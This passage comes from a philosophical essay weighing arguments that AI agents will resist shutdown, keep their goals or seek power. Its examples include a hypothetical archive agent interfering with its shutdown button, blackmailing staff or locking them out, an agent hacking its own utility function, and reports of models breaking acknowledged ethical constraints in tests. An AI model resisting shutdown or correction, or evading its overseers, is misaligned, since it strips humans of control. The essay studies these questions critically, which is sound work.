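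Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. If we swap the values, we get someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't raise the chance of that, even though most rearrangements of the values then favour a crime.

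The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland had nine final outcomes and staying on still had three, the same reasoning would give a probability of 3/4 that the agent chooses Dreamland. A defender who accepts this must also accept that we could make dangerous agents likely to choose Dreamland just by adding more harmless outcomes to it. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see these outcomes as much alike. But then the number of outcomes on each side matters much less than how the agent values them, and we can't work that out without knowing something about the agent.

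Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that learned policies are rarely optimal and shows that many decision rules besides optimal choice also produce power-seeking tendencies. The result therefore extends to imperfect agents, but training can also push such an agent's values in one direction.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does take training into account. They assume that an agent has learned to behave well in the states it met during training, and that every reward function that fits this behaviour is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or go to a state it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of those two states gives another that fits the training just as well but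 makes shutdown the worse choice, as long as the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. So the chance that the agent shuts down is at most about a half, and that chance shrinks as more such states become available.

Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before. Similarly, an archive agent that has learned to stop when the librarians ask on weekdays will probably stop on a Saturday. It is less clear what the agent would do the first time stopping means abandoning a month's work, and that probably depends on what else its training covered.

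### Thornley on the shutdown button

Elliott Thornley's theorem (2024), which Thorstad also sets out, concerns an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. The theorem doesn't involve counting goals.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the librarians press the archive agent's shutdown button if it does nothing. Interfering would lower the chance to 10%, and provoking them would raise it to 90%. The agent assigns a value of 8 to the outcome it expects if it stays on and 5 to the outcome it expects if it is shut down. Doing nothing is worth 6.5 on average, provoking the librarians is worth 5.3, and interfering is worth 7.7, so the agent interferes. If we swap the 8 and the 5, provoking them is worth 7.7, and the agent tries to get itself shut down.

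Thornley proves a general version without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. Five of his six assumptions are fairly familiar conditions on preferences and planning, such as that the agent's preferences aren't circular and that it plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

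The theorem is useful because it shows that even a slight preference against being off is enough. But it doesn't establish how many agents have that preference. It also doesn't cover an agent that dislikes tampering for its own sake, as a well-trained archive agent might.

Thorstad's main criticism is that the model leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, the archive agent might prefer to keep working until the staff ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It might do so because it respects their wishes, or because it takes the request as a sign that something will go wrong if it carries on. Thornley could reply that it is hard to train an agent to respect such requests in every situation. That may well be true, but it is a claim about training that the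 theorem doesn't establish.

Developers might also try to remove the preference that Thornley's theorem starts from. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds without favouring longer or shorter runs. The agents learned this almost perfectly, but they are as likely as not to pass up extra time even when it would let them collect many more coins.

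### Why Gallow gets even odds

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were sampled randomly from all possible desires. Gallow grants the random sampling for the sake of argument, but notes that training Sia for a task may make her more likely to want to do it. Gallow assumes that Sia on average wants every possible outcome equally, that she is as likely to like an outcome by a given amount as to dislike it by that amount, and that how much she wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants any other.

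Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random, then in any one-off decision she is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. Every set of desires has an equally likely opposite, in which whatever was above average is now equally far below it. Switching to the opposite set reverses every preference between two options. So if Sia can take an action that keeps her alive or one that doesn't, the odds that she prefers to stay alive are no better than even.

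This is compatible with the result of Turner and colleagues, who would give staying on a probability of 3/4 in the archive case. The probabilities differ because of what happens after the agent decides to stay on. In the archive case, it then chooses among three outcomes, so we compare shutdown with the best of the three. If the library instead decides by lot whether the agent translates letters, catalogues maps or plays chess, we should compare shutdown with the average of the three, and reversing the desires shows that the odds are even.

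Gallow also finds that when Sia has later choices, she is biased towards options that lead to more of them. So the claim about even odds holds for one-off choices but not for every choice in which survival is at stake, and Gallow and Turner needn't disagree about the archive case as I first described it.

Gallow denies, though, that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take an option that certainly keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so random desires make her much more likely to play, other things being equal. Staying alive usually brings more choices, but in this game the riskier option brings more.

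Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. The second bias fits Bostrom's list best. It describes what a randomly chosen agent would probably do, so it is compatible with the view of Southan, Ward and Semler that no agent is rationally required to keep its goals.

### Agents close to absolute power

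Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the forecast. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, counting a one in three chance of an outcome as a different result from certainty of that outcome. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all an agent that no longer exists can do, and it can also do many other things. Survival therefore adds options and removes none, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it when this requires no sacrifice. Often such an agent would even accept a small sacrifice or risk to survive.

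Tarsney says this involves some idealization, and the archive case shows how much can depend on it. If the agent stays on and does nothing, the library doesn't get its new system and the letters stay untranslated, so shutting down makes something possible that idly staying on does not. Tarsney's reasoning applies much better to an agent that would be switched off and put in storage.

Many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose a library is choosing one of four candidates for director, and the archive agent can either veto one, leaving the other three with equal chances, or back one, giving that candidate a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each. If the agent would be happy with anyone except one terrible candidate, vetoing that candidate guarantees a good result, while backing one of the others gives it only a 5/6 chance. If it wants one particular candidate and dislikes the rest, backing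 that candidate gives it a 1/2 chance, while vetoing another gives it 1/3. Neither option is more powerful for agents in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing how easily the agent is satisfied.

Absolute power doesn't have this problem. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could bring about its favourite, so no option could be better for it, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining that much power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals are constrained by others and seeking power is risky. The archive agent is clearly in this second group.

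### Agents with many goals

Thorstad's most general objection, which underlies the bank robbery example, doesn't depend on any of these models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that showing survival helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with everything the agent cares about. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals and how much weight each has.

I think the best reply is to treat everything an agent wants as one overall ranking of outcomes. Turner's and Tarsney's results are about rankings of this kind, and they don't assume the agent has a single goal.

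A person with ten projects has, if anything, more use for the coming year than a person with one, so having many goals isn't enough to make an agent indifferent to survival. The agent needs a goal that resisting shutdown would damage, such as respecting the library's decisions, and that goal must outweigh the rest.

Defenders can accept this, because Omohundro said from the start that drives appear unless something counteracts them, and for that reason recommended giving systems cooperative goals. They can add that nobody can be sure training has supplied such a goal. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, when put somewhere with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Tarsney notes that the case for worrying requires only that it be hard to be very confident about a system before deploying it. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent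 agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

This is a good argument for caution, but it is weaker than the original forecast because it shows only that we can't rule out resistance from the archive agent, not that we should expect it.

Thorstad is also more optimistic about training. When the language model GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests modern systems won't take instructions as literally as the chess robot does. But the evidence is limited, since a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else when it has a task and the means to finish it.

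Predicting that an agent will pursue something doesn't settle how far it will go to get it. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad argues that fears of catastrophe depend on the claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than Goal Pursuit. Similarly, an archive agent that politely asks for another week and one that blackmails the head librarian are both trying to keep running, but evidence that agents do the first is weak evidence that they will do the second.

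### What would count for and against the forecast

To test the forecast, we need to specify which agents it covers and what they will do. One reasonable version is that capable agents, across a wide range of long-term goals, will usually take an easy opportunity to avoid shutdown if they know that shutdown would stop them from achieving their goals and if nobody has trained them to accept it.

The forecast would gain support if agents translating letters, cataloguing maps and playing chess all tended to resist shutdown. It would gain more if they stopped resisting once they learned that a successor would do the job equally well, because an agent that resists because it has read many stories about machines fighting for their lives has no particular reason to care about the successor. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that resistance should become more common as agents get better at seeing what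 would help them, at least while their other goals stay the same, so evidence that better planners with the same goals resist less would count against it.

The forecast exempts agents whose training has counteracted the drive to survive, so a defender has to say in advance what counts as counteracting it. Otherwise, since developers train nearly all the systems they release to follow instructions, the defender could explain away any agent that doesn't resist shutdown by saying that its training must have counteracted the drive. Training an agent on hundreds of shutdown requests clearly counts. If ordinary helpfulness training also counts, the forecast may cover very few of the systems people use.

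A single agent that fetches milk and doesn't mind being switched off afterwards would be little evidence against Goal Pursuit, because its goal doesn't extend past the errand. Stronger evidence would be an agent translating letters that knows shutdown will leave them untranslated, could easily prevent it, has had no special training to accept it, and allows it anyway. If most capable agents behaved like that, Goal Pursuit would be false of them, even though staying on would have helped each of them finish its work.

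## The view that a proof about rational agents would predict what AI does

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) hopes to use Gewirth's argument for the PGC to guarantee, rather than just forecast, that AI will not wipe out humanity. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems at least as capable as humans of acting on purposes and reasoning about the consequences. He argues that any such system is an agent in Gewirth's sense. If someone can turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof, Kornai expects it to compel these systems to behave morally.

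He expects this to yield enough ethics to rule out the worst behavior, but not a full code. The archive agent might still be rude or slow, but it wouldn't start a fire in the reading room to delay Friday's shutdown.

Kornai describes Gewirth's freedom and well-being as a subset of Omohundro's drives. He thinks Gewirth makes the stronger case for them, since Gewirth calls them necessary for action and not just useful. The two lists overlap only in the agent's concern for itself, including its survival. Omohundro's chess robot values its own survival and has a motive to kill its engineer. Kornai also needs the agent to respect *other* agents' freedom and well-being. That requirement comes from the later and weaker stages of Gewirth's argument and has no counterpart among Omohundro's drives.

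### The method of bounds

Kornai sets a very demanding safety target. Mass extinctions happen naturally about once in 10^8 years, and he wants an AGI to add less risk than that. He allows a processor at most 10^56 logical operations a year, based on the Planck time, a physical limit on how fast anything can compute. An AGI with its finger on the button may then make no more than one fatal error in 10^64 operations. (One operation per Planck time is really about 10^51 a year, which would make the target 10^59, but nothing in his argument depends on the difference.)

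Kornai concludes that no physical lock could be good enough. Physicists have measured one property of the electron to about twelve digits, and they typically need at least two decades to gain another digit. Mathematics is the remaining option, but mathematicians make mistakes too, especially in long proofs. Kornai therefore looks for crude results that are easy to prove, an approach he calls the method of bounds.

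Suppose you own a thousand books, want to keep the best five hundred, and have a computer that can assess a billion selections a second. A rough estimate is enough to show that the computer can't assess every selection of five hundred. There are 2^1000 possible selections of all sizes. Of the 1,001 possible sizes, five hundred has the most selections, so at least 2^1000/1001 selections contain five hundred books. Assessing them all would take more than 10^289 seconds, far longer than the universe will last.

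Kornai points out that some limits hold for any agent, however clever. Nobody can square the circle, that is, use only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. An AGI couldn't do it either, even if it rewrote its own code or ran on hardware we can't imagine. Kornai also cites a theorem of Sylow's about groups, which are sets whose members combine according to certain rules. By this theorem, every group with 63 members contains a smaller group with nine. Kornai says we have already bound all future AGIs to respect this theorem, and that we now need to bind them to ethical principles in the same way.

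### Why the comparison fails

Sylow's theorem limits what can happen. If the archive agent tries to write down a group of 63 members with no subgroup of nine, the result will either contain such a subgroup or not be a group of 63. Kornai adds that a group would have its subgroups even if it believed otherwise.

Gewirth's argument is about what an agent must accept. Suppose the archive agent claims a right to its own memory, and an hour later wipes the map agent's memory to make room for more letters. If Gewirth is right, the archive agent has contradicted itself, but the contradiction didn't stop it from wiping the memory.

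A closer parallel to Gewirth's conclusion comes from geometry. Anyone who accepts the axioms must, to be consistent, deny that the circle can be squared. People break this requirement quite often. Nobody has ever squared the circle, but many people have believed they had, and amateurs went on announcing solutions long after Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that there are none.

If Gewirth's argument works, no agent can deny the PGC and be fully consistent. To predict that the archive agent will accept the PGC, we would also need to know that it is consistent, at least about this. To predict that it will act accordingly, we would need a further link between judgment and action, such as motivational internalism, the view that judging one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it.

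Logicians distinguish necessity from obligation. If it is necessary that the librarians are safe, then they are safe, but if it is only obligatory, they may still be in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls the principle that whatever is obligatory is true "clearly false", because people can violate obligations. The principle was nevertheless a theorem of Ernst Mally's 1926 logic of obligation. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally accepted it reluctantly, because it seemed to follow from premises he could find no fault with.

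Kornai thinks that formalizing Gewirth's argument calls for a logic of necessity rather than obligation, because Gewirth's conclusions are supposed to be logically necessary. But those conclusions are still about what agents ought to do. If agents necessarily ought to respect each other's freedom, it follows only that they ought to. We would need Mally's unwanted theorem to conclude that they will.

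The 10^64 target doesn't carry over either. A group has its subgroups without any working parts, but an agent needs functioning memory and circuits to comply with the PGC. Kornai concedes that a large enough burst of gamma rays could always reset some of an AGI's memory. So the agent's compliance can't be more reliable than its hardware, and Kornai has already argued that nothing physical comes close to the target.

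Kornai's comparison would be more accurate if engineers built the archive agent so that it couldn't send any command without a machine-checked proof that the command respects everyone's freedom and well-being. Kornai comes close to this idea when he suggests that we might eventually equate an AGI with its deductive system, and that we should keep AGIs inside theorem provers until we are satisfied that they are safe. With this design, we could predict a good deal about what the agent would do, provided the hardware worked and the formal description of each command was accurate. But the prediction would be just as good if Gewirth were wrong, because it would depend on the filter, which could enforce an arbitrary rule equally well.

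### Kornai on irrational agents

Kornai anticipates much of this. He cites Robert Nozick's point that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational, so anyone who doesn't mind being called irrational can ignore them. He also admits that contradicting oneself is only mildly painful, as when people think "I know I shouldn't, but" and eat the cheesecake.

Kornai mentions Kierkegaard and Sartre, who saw a divided self as a state of despair. That may be true for some people, but it is unclear whether an archive agent would be distressed by it. Kornai doesn't rely on their view, because he thinks we are very unlikely to build AGIs that are never in conflict with themselves. He recommends research on self-deception in machines, which might, for example, run processes while denying in their own records that those processes exist.

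His treatment of compulsion is less satisfactory. Kornai says that a system with a compulsion too strong to override is an instrument rather than an agent, and that its creator is responsible for what it does. If training made the archive agent so intent on finishing the letters that it couldn't help locking the librarians out, then on Kornai's view Gewirth's argument wouldn't apply to it. This protects the argument from a counterexample, but the librarians would still be locked out, and the argument wouldn't have helped them predict it.

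Kornai also expects more capable AGIs to restrain less capable ones, as competent people tend to restrain incompetent ones. If wickedness is a kind of intellectual incompetence, the most capable systems should be the least wicked. He acknowledges that human societies often fail to exercise this restraint, as in the Third Reich and Cambodia. His usual example of an agent that no argument would sway is Attila the Hun, whom he expects more powerful intelligences to restrain because they accept the PGC.

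But this assumes that the more powerful intelligences accept the PGC and act on it, which the proof was supposed to guarantee. If the library installs a supervisor to watch the archive agent, someone has to predict what the supervisor will do, since it might also have the goal of finishing the letters. Kornai considers a similar case, in which a powerful AGI uses an Attila to do things the PGC forbids. He answers that AGIs that respect the PGC can get ahead of one that doesn't.

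### The hoped-for theorem about fitness

To support that answer, Kornai hopes for a second theorem. He calls one deductive system "ahead" of another on some subject if it can prove more about that subject. The theorem would show that no system can be ahead of the one in which we formalize Gewirth's argument unless it also proves that argument. He calls this a "son of Lindström" theorem, after Per Lindström's result that any logic stronger than first-order logic lacks at least one of two useful properties. Kornai thinks such a theorem would guarantee AGIs that respect the PGC an evolutionary advantage over those that don't.

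This doesn't follow, because an agent can prove the PGC without respecting it. Two copies of the archive agent with the same theorem prover could both derive the PGC, and one could then deceive the librarians. Neither copy is ahead of the other in Kornai's sense, so the honest one has no advantage under his theorem.

Whether the ability to prove more helps a system survive and spread is also an empirical question. When the library renews its contract, it will probably consider translation quality and price, and a system that gave up some deductive power for speed might well win the contract. Kornai's theorem would compare what systems can prove, but it couldn't establish which systems libraries buy or developers copy.

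Another reason Kornai expects selection to favour the PGC is that cooperation often benefits even agents that care only about themselves. This is plausible among agents that can return favours or retaliate, but the PGC also protects agents that can do neither. A system that treated powerful partners well and ignored everyone else might do better than one that respected everyone. Kornai himself cites brood parasitism, in which birds such as cuckoos leave other birds to raise their young, as highly evolved behaviour that would count as immoral.

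Suppose the advantage is real, though. Say that PGC-respecting systems start as 1% of those in use, and that the ratio of their number to the number of other systems grows by 10% a year. They would make up half of all systems after about 48 years. This forecast depends on the 10% figure, which someone would have to estimate by observing real systems. It also describes a population over decades, so it reveals little about what one archive agent will do this Friday. Kornai calls evolution haphazard and probabilistic, so he can hardly expect it to produce an error rate of one in 10^64.

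Kornai also claims that his bound would apply to a singleton (a single dominant system) even if it were free of ordinary evolutionary pressure, but it is hard to see how. If a singleton has no rivals, no fitter system can replace it when it ignores the PGC. Only Gewirth's argument is left to restrain it, and it can ignore that too. Kornai comes close to conceding this when he says that without the second theorem, formalizing Gewirth amounts to studying how to design AGIs that would submit to ethical reasoning *voluntarily*. He thinks that would be worthwhile, and it may be, but it is a much smaller result than a guarantee.

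Kornai also expects evolutionary pressure to make AGIs jealously guard their inputs and outputs and, as long as they strive toward agency, try to get around other agents' attempts to control them. The same process that he hopes will make AGIs moral would then also make them harder to switch off. This forecast of something close to self-preservation rests on the claim about selection, so it would stand even if Gewirth's argument failed.

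### What the computer-checked proof establishes

Kornai wanted someone to formalize Gewirth's argument, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did so in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic). In 2019 they added a stronger version, which proves that from every agent's standpoint, every agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

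The proof begins with the premises of Gewirth's own opening steps. These were not enough, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others:

- If something is an agent, being an agent is essential to what it is.
- If something is possible, and is good for an agent more or less by definition, it ought to come about.
- If something ought to come about, it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when none of the situations still open includes it.

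The proof, applied to the archive agent, first establishes that the agent's freedom and well-being are by definition good for it. They therefore ought to come about, which means they ought to be possible. By the premise about interference, it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim right this way, so the agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being.

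The formal version of the argument covers the step from a necessary good to a right, which Williams disputed. In this version, "ought" applies to a state of affairs, not to a person. The line that the authors gloss as "I ought to pursue my freedom and well-being" literally means that it ought to be the case that I have them. This makes it easy to move to an "ought" that covers everybody. Williams would therefore probably reject the premise that what is good for an agent by definition ought to come about.

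The premise about interference is also odd, because it is an "if and only if" claim. If a flood cuts off the archive agent's power and leaves no way to restore it, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with the agent. Gewirth's defenders could probably find a better premise, but they would then have to check that the proof is still valid.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program to check that their premises don't contradict each other. The program found an example, with one individual and two possible situations, in which all the premises hold. This shows that the premises are consistent, but not that they are true.

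The authors also note that they had to adopt the philosopher David Kaplan's notion of *indexical validity* to verify Gewirth's claim that his conclusion is necessary. A sentence is valid in this sense if it is true in every context in which someone could use it, as "I am here now" is. This seems a reasonable way to capture a judgment that every agent must make from its own standpoint, but it is weaker than truth in every possible situation. Kornai had hoped for a derivation with no extra axioms.

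Even a flawless proof of the PGC from premises that everyone accepted would not make it impossible to violate, as Sylow's theorem is. In the logic that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use, something is obligatory only if it could also fail to happen. So if the archive agent has a right to its freedom and well-being, the formal theorem implies that somebody could violate that right by interfering with them.

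The formalization also bears on Kornai's worry that an AGI might not recognize humans as agents, just as people who believed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds might treat them as automata. From the premise that being an agent is essential, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller derive what they call a kind of ability to recognize other agents. If a librarian is an agent from her own standpoint, she is also an agent from the archive agent's standpoint. But the archive agent may not notice what is true from its standpoint, so it could still take all its emails from the staff to be automatic notifications.

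Formal proofs have become much easier to produce since Kornai wrote. In 2014 nobody had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Kornai thought a mechanized proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers some 20,000 pages, was not yet in sight. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that an Anthropic system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. By November the company Axiom had a formal proof of the classification, discussed in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

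Xena, a blog about formal mathematics, also explains why people still have to read the statement a program has checked. It gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because the software counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An error like that is easy to correct once noticed. It is harder to decide whether a formal definition of "right" or "interference" matches what Gewirth meant, and philosophers may dispute whether what he meant is true.

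A verified proof does support the modest forecast that a system good at checking proofs will probably agree that the PGC follows from these premises. The archive agent could agree and still reject the premise about interference, perhaps because of the flood. It could also accept the PGC and act against it. According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), models in Anthropic's simulated tests sometimes acknowledged ethical constraints and then chose to violate them.

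Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the value of their work doesn't depend on whether Kornai is right. To assess his claim, they planned to build their version of Gewirth's theory into virtual agents and study what the agents did.

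## The view that instrumental convergence is a claim about rationality

Kornai tried to derive a prediction from an argument about requirements. Bostrom offers instrumental convergence as a way of predicting what agents will do, but other philosophers have treated it as a claim about what rationality requires of agents or what they have reason to do.

The way people state the thesis encourages this view. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), for example, concludes that a smart system "may have a reason to stay active", whereas a forecaster would say that the system will probably try to stay active.

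The predictive reading uses rationality as an assumption about how an agent will behave. On Tarsney's account, a means is convergent if pursuing it is instrumentally rational given most final goals. If we can predict that an agent will be at least minimally rational about means, we can predict something about which means it will pursue. A chess player makes a similar assumption when she expects her opponent not to overlook a mate in one. The assumption can be false of a particular agent, and it doesn't imply that the agent ought to be rational.

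### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler's argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* is about goal preservation. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. People who believe in convergence usually also accept Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Those who accept both can't assume that a very intelligent agent has good reasons for its goals, so they have to rely on means-rationality alone.

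Suppose the archive agent gives up its goal on Wednesday night, for no reason, and sits idle on Thursday. On Wednesday it had the goal of getting the letters translated and was busy translating. On Thursday it does nothing to get them translated, but it no longer has that goal. So it never has a goal while failing to take a means that the goal requires. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that means-rationality doesn't prohibit giving the goal up.

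Whether this is right depends on what the means-end requirement says. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, imagines that you are at a fair, intend to ride the rollercoaster, and believe you must stand in line to do so, but don't intend to stand in line. Something has clearly gone wrong, and philosophers describe it in two ways:

- On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you intend to ride and believe you must stand in line, rationality requires you to intend to stand in line.
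- On the *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires you to avoid the combination. You can intend to stand in line, stop intending to ride, or stop believing that riding requires it.

The narrow reading causes trouble if we assume that people ought to do whatever rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. The narrow reading implies that the ruler ought to intend the killing, while the wide reading allows the ruler to comply by giving up power.

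The wide reading suits the timing argument because an agent can comply by dropping the goal. But the narrow reading has the same implication for Thursday, since its requirement applies only to agents that have the goal. The harder case is Wednesday night, when the agent still has the goal and is deciding whether to keep it.

### Marian and the button

A critic in the online discussion of the paper focused on that moment, using a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

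According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer has the goal on the second. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to getting the wall painted.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that you normally violate means-rationality if you ensure now that you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian fails to achieve her goal *because she has abandoned it*, she fails only after the goal has stopped being hers.

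The critic answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, not failing to achieve the goal. This seems right. Suppose a woman intends to catch the first ferry and believes she won't wake up without an alarm, but doesn't set one. She is incoherent that evening even if a noise wakes her in time. If she sets the alarm and the crew cancels the ferry, she fails without being irrational. So it doesn't matter much whether Marian still has her goal when the wall goes unpainted.

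But the story leaves open what Marian is thinking when she ignores the button. She might have decided that she doesn't care about the wall after all, and so given up her intention, which the wide-scope reading allows. If it were irrational to give up a goal just because doing so prevents you from achieving it, nobody could rationally give up learning the cello. The critic could reply that people who give up the cello usually have something better to do, whereas Marian has no competing goal. That may be a fair complaint about her reasons for changing her ends, but means-rationality has no rule about such reasons.

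Alternatively, Marian might still fully intend to paint the wall, see that she must press the button now, and watch television instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most philosophers think this kind of incoherence violates some requirement.

The word "now" matters here. The encyclopedia describes a student who intends to earn a doctorate but doesn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork. She isn't clearly incoherent, because she can trust herself to form that intention later. Marian can't trust herself to form hers later, because by tomorrow she won't want the wall painted.

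The timing argument therefore seems to work for an agent that gives up its goal, but not for one that keeps the goal and fails to act on it. Suppose the library plans to retrain the archive agent on Friday to catalogue maps. If the agent loses interest in the letters on Thursday, it has broken no rule about means. But it is incoherent if it still intends to finish them itself, believes that only an objection that day would stop the retraining, and doesn't object.

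### Agents that score the future by their present goals

Several readers thought the paper was wrong about what AI researchers mean by a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. The readers had in mind a rule that scores whole futures, which an agent uses to compare its options.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents of this second kind. In one of their models, the agent chooses at every step both what to do in the world and which *utility function* (a rule that gives scores between 0 and 1) it will have at the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's abilities by letting it make any such change at any time.

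One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command resets its utility function to give the maximum value whatever happens. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose the archive agent finds a similar bug with two working days left. By its present goal, a day of translating scores 0.6 and an idle day scores 0. If it uses the bug, its new goal will give every day a score of 1, and it will stop translating. (The paper also gives later scores less weight, which makes no difference to the choices here.) The agent might be one of three types:

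- A *realistic* agent foresees that it will stop translating and scores this by its present goal. Keeping the goal is worth 1.2 and changing it is worth 0, so it keeps the goal.
- A *hedonistic* agent scores each day by whatever goal it will have on that day. Keeping the goal is worth 1.2 and changing it is worth 2, so it changes the goal.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present goal but doesn't foresee that the change will affect its behaviour. Both options seem to be worth 1.2, so it might change the goal without seeing any harm in it.

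Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the realistic agent in effect leaves the agent unmodified. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does so. This difference matters for forecasts because an agent with several equally good policies might follow one that changes its goal. The newer theorem still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster without altering what it does.

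*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the same reasoning informally. If an entity is purely fixated on maximizing its utility function and intelligent enough to foresee that an action would alter that function, it will never choose that action. Both conditions are needed, because the hedonistic agent isn't fixated on its *present* function and the ignorant agent can't foresee the change.

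This is a serious problem for the timing argument if means-rationality requires an agent to choose the option that is best by its present scores. The realistic agent would then choose 0 over 1.2 on the only scale it has when it chooses. One reader suggested that the paper must be assuming agents that either ignore the future or don't judge it by their current goal. Southan denied both, saying that abandoning a goal doesn't need to satisfy anything because it doesn't dissatisfy anything.

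That reply is plausible for an end that an agent merely intends, since people can give up an intention without ranking the result above or below anything else, but much less plausible for an agent that has already ranked all the futures open to it and put the one without translations at the bottom. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what having a goal means, and the timing argument is strongest against people who think of goals as intentions.

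The theorem establishes how an agent of each type would behave, but it doesn't show that the hedonistic agent is irrational, because that agent maximizes its own score as successfully as the realistic one does. To apply the theorem to the archive agent, we would need to know which type the agent resembles, and a system trained on human text might not closely resemble any of them.

### What is left of the forecast

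In the same discussion, Southan wrote that the timing argument "isn't a prediction about what an agent will do". Rational agents may still tend to keep their goals even if reason doesn't require it, just as most people take the same seats at every weekly meeting.

If the argument succeeds, a forecaster can no longer predict that the archive agent will keep its goal on the grounds that it is rational and rationality requires agents to keep their goals. The forecaster can still predict that the agent will probably keep its goal, because the agent judges its plans by its present goal and keeping that goal would help to achieve it. Omohundro's original argument was closer to this second version, which doesn't assume a requirement of rationality.

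One reader predicted, without relying on instrumental rationality alone, that AI systems will probably care about their goals in a way that leads them to protect those goals. The reader's reasons were that humans are roughly like this, current systems seem to be a bit like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible and said that the paper had "a narrow target". Southan's reservation was that such an argument depends on AI being somewhat familiar, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behavior of even a completely alien superintelligence. This limitation matters little for the archive agent, which people built to do a human job.

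The discussion so far has been about keeping goals. Tarsney and Gallow (in *Instrumental Convergence?*) both treat survival as a separate candidate for a convergent means, and it isn't obvious that the timing argument extends to survival. One might try to extend it by pointing out that a system has no goals once it is off. If the archive agent lets someone switch it off, it will have no goals when the letters go untranslated.

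But the same reasoning would apply to a novelist who is determined to finish her book, knows she will die without a certain medicine, and doesn't bother to take it. She won't have the goal when the book goes unfinished, because she will be dead, but she has clearly made a mistake about means. This is another reason to doubt the paper's answer to the delay objection, which seems to imply that she hasn't made one.

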